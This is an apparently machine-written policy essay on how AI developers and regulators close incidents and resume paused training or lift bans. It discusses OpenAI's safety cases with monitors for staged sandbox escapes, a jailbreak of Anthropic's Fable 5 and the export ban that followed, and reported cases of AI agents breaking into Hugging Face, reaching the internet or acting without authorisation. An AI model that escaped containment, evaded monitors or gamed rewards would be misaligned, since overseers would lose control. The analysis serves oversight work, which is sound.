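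Bu Shuqing (卜淑情)'s *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the most detailed account of the proposal. Under its technical measures, staff and AI agents review the training data, repair tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that OpenAI wants specific thresholds at which test awareness would block a training run.

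The safety case must also cover containment and monitoring. The developer uses versions of the model saved during training to attack the sandboxes and their host systems, and keeps tamper-proof records of agents' actions. Monitors have to catch a high share of the known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

Another staff member then looks for holes in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and presents both in a dissent report. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the argument. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must begin pausing every affected run.

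The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or public deployment, so a training run that meets them could still produce a model that is unsafe to release.

### How a safety case makes a restart testable

A safety case breaks a vague claim, such as being "confident" that a run is safe, into specific claims that evidence can contradict. For a pause like the one in September, it might include the following claims, in which the figures are illustrative.

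| Claim | Evidence before the restart | Finding that would stop the run again |
|---|---|---|
| Models in this run can't reach the live internet | The strongest available model attacks the repaired environment for 5,000 hours and fails | Any unauthorised connection |
| Monitors would notice an escape | They flag at least 297 of 300 staged escapes within a minute | Staff find an escape in the logs that monitors missed |
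| The run would stop in time | Every one of 50 unannounced drills ends within 35 seconds | A drill or real alert fails to stop the run |
| Training does not reward escapes | Reviewers find no reward for escaping in a random sample of tasks | The model earns a higher score by breaking its limits |

If a model reaches the internet through a misconfigured service, the first claim is false, even if the monitors catch it immediately. The developer then has to find out why its attack missed that service, fix the service and repeat the attack. It can't restart because the other claims had good results, but it doesn't have to reconsider every detail of the training data unless something has cast doubt on that evidence.

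The case should also specify when its evidence expires. Training makes a model more capable, so the version that attacks the environment before a run may be much weaker than the one the run produces. If the starting model can solve 40% of a set of escape tasks, the developer could treat the case as valid only until the model can solve 50%. At that point, the run would pause while the newer version attacks the environment.

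### Objections to relying on safety cases

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new kinds of complexity emerge at each level of capability. Engineers can inspect an aircraft, but a safety case for a training run is partly a prediction about a model that doesn't exist yet. Smaller steps between tests reduce this problem but don't remove it.

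Another objection is that the people who write a safety case usually want the project to continue. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. OpenAI's dissent report responds directly to this kind of failure. It will be much less effective if its author works for the same manager as the training team or has only two days to read the evidence.

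Researchers also disagree about how to adapt safety cases to AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the debate "nascent" and set out to rethink its foundations. Under their definition, a safety case has to show that a system is "acceptably safe" in a given context. Somebody still has to decide what is acceptable, and a well-organised argument can hide that nobody has.

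Mowshowitz's response to OpenAI's proposal is probably the fairest. He doesn't know whether the proposal would be enough, but thinks it would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice if fully implemented. The objections are good reasons to distrust a safety case that only its authors have read, but weaker reasons to restart training without one, because the same uncertainties would remain and be harder to see.

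### Restart standards published since

By early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appeared to have published a general standard for restarting paused training. OpenAI resumed its work three days after proposing safety cases but, as far as is known, has not published one for that restart. OpenAI said in its 18 November post that it now requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. OpenAI's safety review applies between stages of development, but a paused run may need to resume within the same stage.

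OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide capability limits, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before exceeding each one. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify how a developer would pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary.

The guidelines of 28 September are still the closest thing to a restart rule. If a new problem can invalidate a safety case and stop the run, the developer would presumably have to repair the case before resuming. Outsiders could check the repair only if the developer published the original claim, the evidence against it and the new test result.

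## What regulators require, and how one government ban was lifted

OpenAI and Anthropic did not need outside approval for their restarts, and the main laws on frontier AI would not have required it. The European Union and three US states have set deadlines for reporting a serious AI incident. Only the EU's rules are known to define when an incident is over, and they leave that decision to the developer. A government can also restrict a model, as the US Commerce Department did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and must then decide when to lift the restriction.

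### How the EU's code defines a resolved incident

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The details are in a code of practice, which developers can sign as a way of complying with the Act. The relevant part is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A developer that has signed the code sends its reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

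- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law

The reporting period starts when the developer learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The first report covers the dates, the victims, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must add an analysis of the root cause and any related pattern, such as a series of near misses.

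The code defines an incident as resolved once the developer has "adopted corrective measures" to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The developer doesn't have to test the measures, search for similar cases or wait to see whether the incident recurs. It may not even have to know the cause, because the root cause analysis can follow up to 60 days later. Arguably, nobody can assess a risk properly without knowing its cause, but the definition doesn't make that explicit.

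The break-in at Hugging Face shows why the word "adopted" matters. Suppose OpenAI had reported it under the code as a serious cybersecurity breach. The company connected the intrusion with its own agents on 20 July, so the first report would have been due by 25 July and an update by 22 August. OpenAI described its repairs on 26 August. If it had declared the incident resolved that day, its duty to send updates would have ended, and the final report would have been due by 25 October. On 20 September a model in training reached the internet through another gap. OpenAI might have had to report that as a new incident if it was serious enough, but under the definition the old one would have stayed resolved.

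The deadlines also give developers a reason to declare an incident resolved early, because doing so ends the four-weekly updates. But the final report isn't due while the incident remains open, so a developer that would rather not explain the cause has a reason to wait. Changing "adopted" to "adopted and successfully tested" would make an early declaration much harder to justify. Preventing long delays would require a different change, such as a fixed date for the root cause analysis.

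### What the Commission can do if it disagrees

The code gives the AI Office no power to reject a developer's claim that an incident is resolved. A Commission that thought the developer had stopped too early would have to use its general powers over the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* page reproduces these from the AI Act. The Commission may request that a developer do any of the following:

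- comply with its basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation
- reduce a systemic risk, if the Commission has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern"
- restrict, withdraw or recall the model

The Act allows the Commission to fine a developer that fails to comply with such a request. Even so, these powers are poorly suited to disputes over whether an incident should be closed. The basic duties do not include incident reporting, which a different article covers. To demand a better repair, the Commission would need to evaluate the model and show that the risk affects the EU as a whole. A fault that let agents break into one company might not meet that standard.

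Before requesting anything, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This is the closest the EU's rules come to a formal closure, because a public authority makes the decision and can enforce the commitments afterwards. But the decision closes the Commission's case about a risk, which may differ from the incident that prompted the case. The article also has no test for whether the commitments are good enough, and no procedure for ending a restriction or recall.

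### Three state laws that stop at the first report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers a narrower set of events. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) archives the full text. A "critical safety incident" includes a death or injury resulting from a developer's loss of control over a model or unauthorised access to its weights, and a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of such a catastrophe.

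As far as is known, the break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it would have qualified only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company in this dangerous way. If an incident falls outside the definition, the developer doesn't have to report it and the state has no incident to close.

A developer must report a qualifying incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report gives the date of the incident, why it qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. If the developer learns more, it may file an amended report but doesn't have to. The office reviews the reports it receives and, from 2027, will publish anonymised totals each year. SB 53 doesn't require a final report, define when an incident is resolved or give the office power to keep a case open.

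Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) closely follows California's law but shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours. New York's RAISE Act, whose final version the governor signed in March 2026, also sets a 72-hour deadline. Incident reporting under the Illinois and New York laws begins on 1 January 2027.

| Rules | First report | Later reports | Definition of "resolved" | Who can refuse a closure |
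|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Updates at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution | The developer has adopted corrective measures | Nobody directly. The Commission can request further measures or a restriction on the model |
| California SB 53 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Optional amended report | None | Nobody. A state office reviews reports |
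| New York RAISE Act | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | A new state office may require follow-up reports | None known | Nobody known, though the new office can make rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Optional amended report | None | Nobody. A state agency and the attorney general review reports |

New York has the best chance of filling the gap without a new law. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, the state's Department of Financial Services will open an AI office on 1 January 2027 that can require follow-up reports after an incident. The office could require these reports to explain what the developer repaired, how it tested the repair and why it considers the incident closed.

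The omission makes more sense given what legislators wanted from the reports. California's legislators expected the reports to help the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" to dangerous new capabilities. New York's amended law, as given by the State Senate, keeps the monitoring but drops "assess" and "respond". A state that mainly wants to know about incidents can manage without rules for ending them, but its information will be out of date if an incident changes after the first report.

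### Indirect checks on closing an incident

California and Illinois both bar developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it, unless the developer spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds. A developer could therefore break the law by claiming to have repaired the catastrophic fault behind a closed incident when it knew it had not.

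Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they respond to critical safety incidents. The state can take a developer to court for ignoring conditions for closing an incident, but only if the developer included them in its framework. Anyone writing such conditions should therefore expect a court to read them closely.

From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the rules on frameworks. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe any material departure from the rules. An auditor could discover that a developer had closed an incident without meeting its own conditions, although perhaps a year too late to affect the response. The maximum fine in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. BillTrack50, another legislation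 tracker, gives the same figures for New York.

The Illinois law also requires large developers to let safety staff report serious dangers anonymously within the company, and to give the person who made the report monthly updates. The state agency has no similar right to updates on an incident, so an employee who reports a danger internally could know more about the investigation than the regulator.

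### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

None of the three state laws includes a power to withdraw a dangerous model. In June 2026 the federal government found such a power in export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

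The government learned of the researchers' report, and on 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied to foreigners both inside the United States and abroad. Fortune (2026) reported that it included Anthropic employees who were not US citizens. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, the company switched off both models for everyone.

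CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not itself require a general shutdown. But Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known use of American export controls of this kind.

On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Four days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ended the controls on both models, which had lasted 18 days. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter, which told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of either model. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

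### The repair and its tests

Anthropic's main repair was a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. In a small fraction of cases, Fable 5 may still give information that Anthropic considers too vague to help an attacker. The company didn't say how many attempts it tested. If two out of 300 attempts had failed to be blocked, for example, the success rate would be 99.3%, but the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 2.4%.

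A blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws as Fable 5 and write the same demonstration of an attack. If so, the repair does little to limit what an attacker could get with this technique, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request. The repair matters mainly if the technique would have unlocked something only Fable 5 can do, and Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability.

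The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had already given Fable 5 an unusually wide "safety margin" by deliberately blocking many requests that were probably safe. Some jailbreaks only get the model to answer requests within this margin. Others unlock a specific harmful ability, and the most serious unlock a whole class of harmful abilities.

Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in the mildest group. That classification is open to question because, in its own explanation, Anthropic treats searching for flaws as ambiguous and building a chain of attacks as clearly dangerous. Code that demonstrates one attack falls between the two, and the Commerce Department may have considered it closer to clearly dangerous.

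The only outside tester Anthropic names is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which tests AI models for the government. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's opinion is valuable because it is independent of Anthropic, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the ban. CAISI does not appear to have published its results.

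CAISI's reported verdict also doesn't easily explain the decision to lift the ban. If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, their strength can't be why the models were safe enough on 30 June but not on 12 June. Either the ban was unnecessary from the start, or the department had a concern that the verdict doesn't cover.

### No published criteria for lifting the ban

The Commerce Department does not appear to have published any criteria for ending the ban, either when it imposed the controls or when it lifted them. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick gave a brief explanation on the social network X, describing two weeks of work with Anthropic to ensure that Fable 5 had "alignment" with US interests. He may have used the word more broadly than AI researchers do. An outsider can't check whether a model is aligned with a country's interests without a definition of those interests.

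The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic lists four, without calling them conditions for lifting the ban:

1. Government testers will get early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
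2. Anthropic will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share new safeguards for independent testing.
3. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
4. It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

These commitments may well be useful, but most concern future models. Only the second would clearly help if someone found another way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic also says the list partly reflects work it was already doing with the government.

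The public evidence could support several different reasons for lifting the ban, and each would lead to a different closing condition.

| Possible reason | Public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The first assessment overstated the danger | Anthropic says weaker models could do the same things | Details of the tests, and confirmation from outside the company |
| The repair reduced the danger | A block rate of over 99%, and CAISI's opinion | The number of attempts, and CAISI's results |
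| Anthropic's promises reduce future risk | Four commitments | Any sign of how much the decision depended on them |
| The models serve US interests | Lutnick's statement | A definition |

The department never said which reason was decisive, so another developer facing a similar order couldn't tell what to prove. If it was the first reason, the department could have lifted the ban without any repair. If it was the repair, a failure of the classifier should bring the ban back. If it was the promises, the department needs to watch whether Anthropic keeps them.

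### What stayed restricted

Lutnick's letter also covered Mythos 5, but Anthropic restored that model only to the US organisations the government had approved. It was still working with the government on access for other Project Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. The approved list therefore remained in use after the order behind it had ended. Anthropic had never planned to offer Mythos 5 to everyone, so some restriction was always likely. But neither Anthropic nor the department is known to have published a condition for adding the remaining partners.

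An informal restriction is harder to close than a formal one. A company can challenge a formal order in court, and the public can see when the government withdraws it. The German broadcaster DW reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. If such a request is never written down, outsiders may not learn its terms or whether it is still in force.

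### The argument that the ban was too broad

Anthropic was the most prominent critic of the ban. According to Greenberg Traurig, the company called the jailbreak narrow on 12 June and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. It did not object to government bans in principle. The EIN Presswire press release *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company as wanting a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

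The restriction was also a poor match for the problem. A jailbreak works for anyone who types it, so barring foreigners would have left an American criminal free to use the technique. The order also covered Mythos 5, although Amazon's report concerned safeguards specific to Fable 5. It kept Anthropic's non-citizen staff away from the models when some of them might have helped with the repair. Even a few days' notice might have let the company keep serving customers whose nationality it could check.

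Anthropic tested whether the technique gave attackers anything new. Several less capable models could identify the same flaws. In a second test, all eight models that Anthropic named could write the same demonstration of an attack, including Kimi K2.7, which a Chinese company develops. If these results are right, the ban denied foreigners very little that they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this finding, and it did not explain how it ran the comparison. The method matters because a model can find a flaw much more easily if the tester has already pointed it to the right code.

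The best defence of the ban is that the government had to act before it knew all this. On 12 June it had a report of a working jailbreak in one of the world's most capable hacking models. A successful attack could do permanent damage, while officials could reverse a ban within days. That argument supports a short emergency ban, but it weakens as evidence arrives. A ban justified this way should also expire automatically unless the government gives reasons for renewing it.

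### The argument that it ended too soon

A critic on the other side could say that Anthropic addressed one jailbreak technique when the danger was jailbreaks in general. Anthropic itself thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it expects people to find more. By 30 June, nobody had found one that unlocked a wide range of Fable 5's dangerous abilities. But outsiders had had little time to look, because the model was public for only about three days before Anthropic switched it off.

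Fable 5 also returned almost everywhere at once. Anthropic could have started with customers it had vetted and opened the model to the public after several weeks without a serious jailbreak. Its programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks began only as the model returned. The government did not announce what kind of jailbreak would make it reimpose the controls.

Later events give this argument only limited support. In July and August, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on its own during tests, whereas Amazon's report was about people misusing Fable 5. The incidents don't show that the repair failed, but they do suggest that the ban, prompted by one jailbreak and lifted after a repair for it, left another danger of the same underlying model largely unexamined.

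The public evidence better supports the claim that the ban was too broad than the claim that it was too short. The mismatch between a restriction based on nationality and the risk of jailbreaking is clear from the order itself. Whether 18 days was enough depends on test results that neither Anthropic nor the government is known to have published in full.

### A severity scale for the next jailbreak

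Anthropic argues that part of the problem was the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It has begun drafting a scale with four criteria, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic has not published scores for Amazon's jailbreak, so the last column is an estimate based on the company's account.

| Criterion | Low score | High score | Amazon's jailbreak |
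|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts | Low, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack | Probably low |
| Ease of use in an attack | It needs skill and many attempts | It works at the first or second try | Unknown |
| Discoverability | It needs specialist knowledge | It is widely known and online | Probably low at first |

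A government could use a scale like this to decide when to lift a ban as well as when to impose one. It could impose a ban only when a jailbreak scores high on both capability gain and ease of use, and lift it when an outside tester finds that a repair has lowered the ease-of-use score. Under that rule, Amazon's jailbreak would probably not have led to a ban.

Capability gain would be a worse basis for lifting a ban. The draft scores it by comparing a jailbreak with existing tools, so the score can fall when a competitor releases a stronger model, as DeepSeek's levels can. The discoverability score, by contrast, would stay high even after a perfect repair, because a technique that has spread online stays there. A government should therefore retest the repaired model instead of waiting for the total score to fall.

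The draft also sets no score at which anyone must act. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate a power grid, Anthropic promises to start work on temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It has not proposed a score at which a government should restrict a model or restore access to it. Regulators should set those thresholds, because the companies drafting the scale would be bound by them.

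## Who signs, in what stages, and what reopens the case

The Commerce Department could lift its ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without publishing a test because no rule required one. A developer that writes its own closing conditions can be more open, but besides good evidence it needs somebody with the authority to reject that evidence. The conditions must also specify what happens if nobody decides, how quickly access returns and what would reopen the case. Aviation, counter-terrorism, public health and medicine have all dealt with these problems, with mixed success.

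### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and an automatic system repeatedly pushed it down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and let it fly again 20 months later, on 18 November 2020.

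Boeing had hoped for a return by the end of 2019. That December the FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, told the company that its schedule was unrealistic. The FAA eventually required:

- new software that compares two sensors and can't repeatedly overpower the pilots
- changes to the wiring that controls the tail
- new training for pilots, including time in a simulator
- a sensor test and a flight without passengers for each stored aircraft

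The FAA published a draft of the technical requirements for public comment. Dickson and the agency's own pilots flew the repaired aircraft. The FAA also decided to inspect each newly built 737 MAX itself before certifying it, a job it had previously delegated to Boeing.

An AI regulator could copy most of this. It could name the repairs it wants, let outsiders criticise the list and run its own tests.

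The case also shows that regulators can be unreliable. The FAA had approved the original design after letting Boeing's employees do much of the checking, and it grounded the aircraft later than many foreign regulators did. The 20 months the process took would also be a problem for AI. An airliner can stay in service for decades, so it is still worth repairing after that long, but an AI developer would probably have replaced its model by then, and the regulator might end up approving a system that nobody wanted to use.

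### Comparing four decision-makers

A developer could give the decision to its executives, an internal safety board, an outside evaluator or a regulator. The times below are rough estimates.

| Decision-maker | Time needed | Power to refuse closure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Hours | Full | They answer for the cost of delay |
| Internal safety board | Days | Depends on company rules | Executives may choose its members or control its information |
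| Outside evaluator | Weeks | Only if a contract grants it | The developer pays for the work or controls access |
| Regulator | Weeks to months | Only if a law grants it | It may lack technical staff or face political pressure |

Executives are well placed to stop a dangerous activity, because they can act immediately and a mistaken stop usually does limited damage. Restarting it should also require approval from someone else. For an incident that stayed inside the company, a safety board whose members have no responsibility for the product may be enough. If the incident harmed outsiders or involved a model at a critical capability threshold, an outside evaluator should also have to confirm the evidence. A regulator's approval makes most sense when a mistake could cause large-scale, irreversible harm.

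Adding signatures doesn't help much if the signers all rely on the same evidence. If two reviewers each approve 10% of the cases they should refuse, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly approve only 1% of such cases. But if the second reviewer only reads a file the first prepared, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the figure could stay close to 10%. The outside evaluator should therefore choose some of the tests and have access to the original logs.

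Shared authority can also leave nobody responsible. One named person or committee should sign the closure, and anyone else who can block it should have to give written reasons for doing so by a set date.

### Who signs at OpenAI and Anthropic

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on whether to release a model and accept the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group only advises. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, company leadership appoints the group's members and chair for renewable one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group, which explicitly has no power to "filibuster".

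The board is a stronger check because its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision. But if the board doesn't have to approve a restart beforehand, it may learn of a bad decision only after the work has resumed. For the purposes of European law, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee how the company handles large-scale risks, according to its Frontier Governance Framework.

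These rules cover releases and risk acceptance. Neither framework names the person who closes an incident. OpenAI's September guidelines would give senior leaders a veto over training runs, and that veto could easily be extended to closing incidents.

Under the second version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying it out, jointly made the final decisions on thresholds and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust received information about those decisions. Version 3.0 is not known to have given any outsider a veto. The trust approves the outside reviewers of Risk Reports, but those reviewers don't decide when a restriction ends.

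### The September pledges to embed evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give outsiders much more access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that Anthropic followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and the training process. Nolan (2026) described the access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied on X that his company would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

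Two months later, both companies had partly kept their promises. OpenAI had signed its agreements with outside assessors, but Apollo Research's agreement gave it less access than employees have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He proposed requiring them by law and hoped to "formalize" Anthropic's own voluntary steps over time.

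Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is only partly apt, because a bank supervisor works for a public authority that can give the bank orders, while an evaluator such as METR depends on an agreement with the company. Amodei wanted evaluators to confirm that companies had taken enough time to make their models safe, but he didn't propose letting them block a release or a restart.

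The evaluators could still make closures more reliable. If they work inside the company during an incident, they can keep their own copy of the evidence and see what staff believed before anyone knew the outcome. A developer could let them decide particular questions, such as whether a log search was complete, without giving them the whole decision to close the incident.

An evaluator who checks only whether a company follows its own rules may approve a company with weak rules. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and doubts that running AI companies well will be enough to control the risks. If he is right, an honest report that Anthropic has met its conditions would not show that reopening a system is safe. Evaluators should therefore be free to say whether a condition is too weak, not just whether the developer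 has met it.

### What happens if nobody decides

A restriction can last until somebody lifts it or lapse unless somebody renews it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI chose the first approach for the affected research. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said the work would stop for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. An open-ended restriction still protects the public if the reviewers are late, but it can also outlast its purpose.

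An official who lowered the US terrorism alert level would have been blamed for a later attack, but nobody was blamed for leaving it unchanged. The scale, introduced in March 2002, had five colours, from green for a low risk to red for a severe one. In nine years, the national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour. The level for air travel stayed at orange, one step higher, from August 2006 until the system ended. A review panel found in 2009 that the public was at best indifferent to the system and at worst had lost confidence in it.

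In April 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded threat levels with alerts about particular threats. Each alert would have an expiry date, which the department could extend. The department issued none over the next four years. In December 2015 it added a milder notice called a bulletin. Bulletins also expired, but the department issued one after another for years. The expiry dates gave officials regular chances to end the warnings, but didn't ensure that they would.

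The World Health Organization (WHO) has a similar rule for international health emergencies. Its temporary recommendations, such as checks on travellers, expire after three months unless its director-general extends them, normally after consulting an expert committee. The rules also bar extensions beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the emergency began. Yet WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 and was still extending its recommendations in 2025. The extensions may have been sensible because polio was still spreading, but they show that a time limit can be weak when the underlying problem persists.

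Automatic expiry carries a different risk for AI. Suppose a restriction lapses unless a committee renews it every three months, and the committee has a 5% chance of missing each deadline. Over two years (eight deadlines), the chance of an accidental lapse is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. That is far too high if the restriction is the only thing keeping a dangerous model from the public.

The default should depend on the measure:

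- A restriction based on a model's abilities should last until somebody lifts it, because the abilities don't disappear with time.
- An emergency government ban should lapse unless officials publish reasons for renewing it.
- Extra monitoring after an incident can also lapse, as long as ordinary monitoring continues.

If a restriction doesn't expire automatically, the developer can set a date by which the decision-maker has to renew, loosen or lift it. If the date passes without a decision, the restriction stays and the case goes to a higher authority, such as the full board. The decision-maker should also state at each renewal what evidence is still missing. If the same evidence is missing at three renewals in a row, either nobody is collecting it or it can't be collected.

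### Letting access return in stages

Medicine has a precedent for a staged return. In February 2005 the makers of natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, suspended sales after some patients developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. The US Food and Drug Administration let the drug return in June 2006, but only for registered patients. Doctors had to check them three and six months after the first dose and every six months after that. The agency still put the risk of infection at about 1 in 1,000, but it had limited who faced that risk and made sure that somebody would notice new cases.

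AI developers can restore access in several ways, and each leaves something untested.

| Access returns by | Example from 2026 | What the first stage may not test |
|---|---|---|
| User group | Mythos 5 returned first to approved US organisations | How the safeguards cope with attackers |
| Function | OpenAI at first allowed only defensive uses of Astra | The functions that are still blocked |
| Workload | OpenAI cleared research jobs one at a time | Faults that arise when jobs share a service |
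| Stage of development | OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release | How the model behaves with wider access |

Restarting workloads separately may be the most practical choice when the fault lies in the developer's own systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new security requirements caused significant costs and delays to its research. Clearing jobs separately at least kept some of the work going.

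Evidence from one stage may not carry over to the next. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, because it is less certain at that stage how a model will behave. Once staff use the model, they may give it access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, as ITHome reports. The fact that a model never escaped from its sandbox does not show that it would handle that access well. Approval for internal use should therefore require tests of the model's behaviour with realistic access.

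Developers also need to choose the size of each step. Suppose forty customers make 2,000 agent runs a day in total, and 30 days pass without an incident. By the rule of three, 60,000 runs without an incident give an upper bound of 1 incident in 20,000 runs. If the developer then opens the system to the public and use rises to a million runs a day, there could still be as many as 50 incidents a day within that bound. If use instead rises tenfold, to 20,000 runs a day, the bound allows at most one a day. The developer could watch that stage for another month before expanding again.

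This calculation assumes the new users behave like the old ones. Use by trusted customers can reveal accidents, but these customers probably won't try to misuse the system, so the developer needs adversarial testing before it admits people it hasn't vetted.

Each stage also needs to be reversible. ITHome reports that OpenAI has built its control for stopping research models into the system that runs them, so stopping a model doesn't depend on each research job having its own working off switch. A developer can use such a control to reverse a stage quickly, but not to undo the publication of a model's weights, so publication should come last, if at all.

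### What reopens a closed case

When a developer closes an incident, it accepts an explanation of what happened and evidence that the repair works. A reopening trigger is an event, named at closure, that would cast enough doubt on the explanation or the evidence to reopen the case automatically. Without one, staff would have to persuade managers to reopen a case that the managers may prefer to forget.

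| Trigger | Precise wording | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A recurrence | An agent again uses a password that nobody gave it | Stop the agent and search for similar cases |
| A more capable model | A new model scores at least 10 points higher on the escape tests | Repeat the attack on the repair before the model runs there |
| A failed safeguard | Monitors miss more than 5 of 100 staged violations | Restore the earlier restriction until the monitors pass |
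| New evidence about the cause | Investigators reproduce the incident without the supposed cause | Reopen the investigation |

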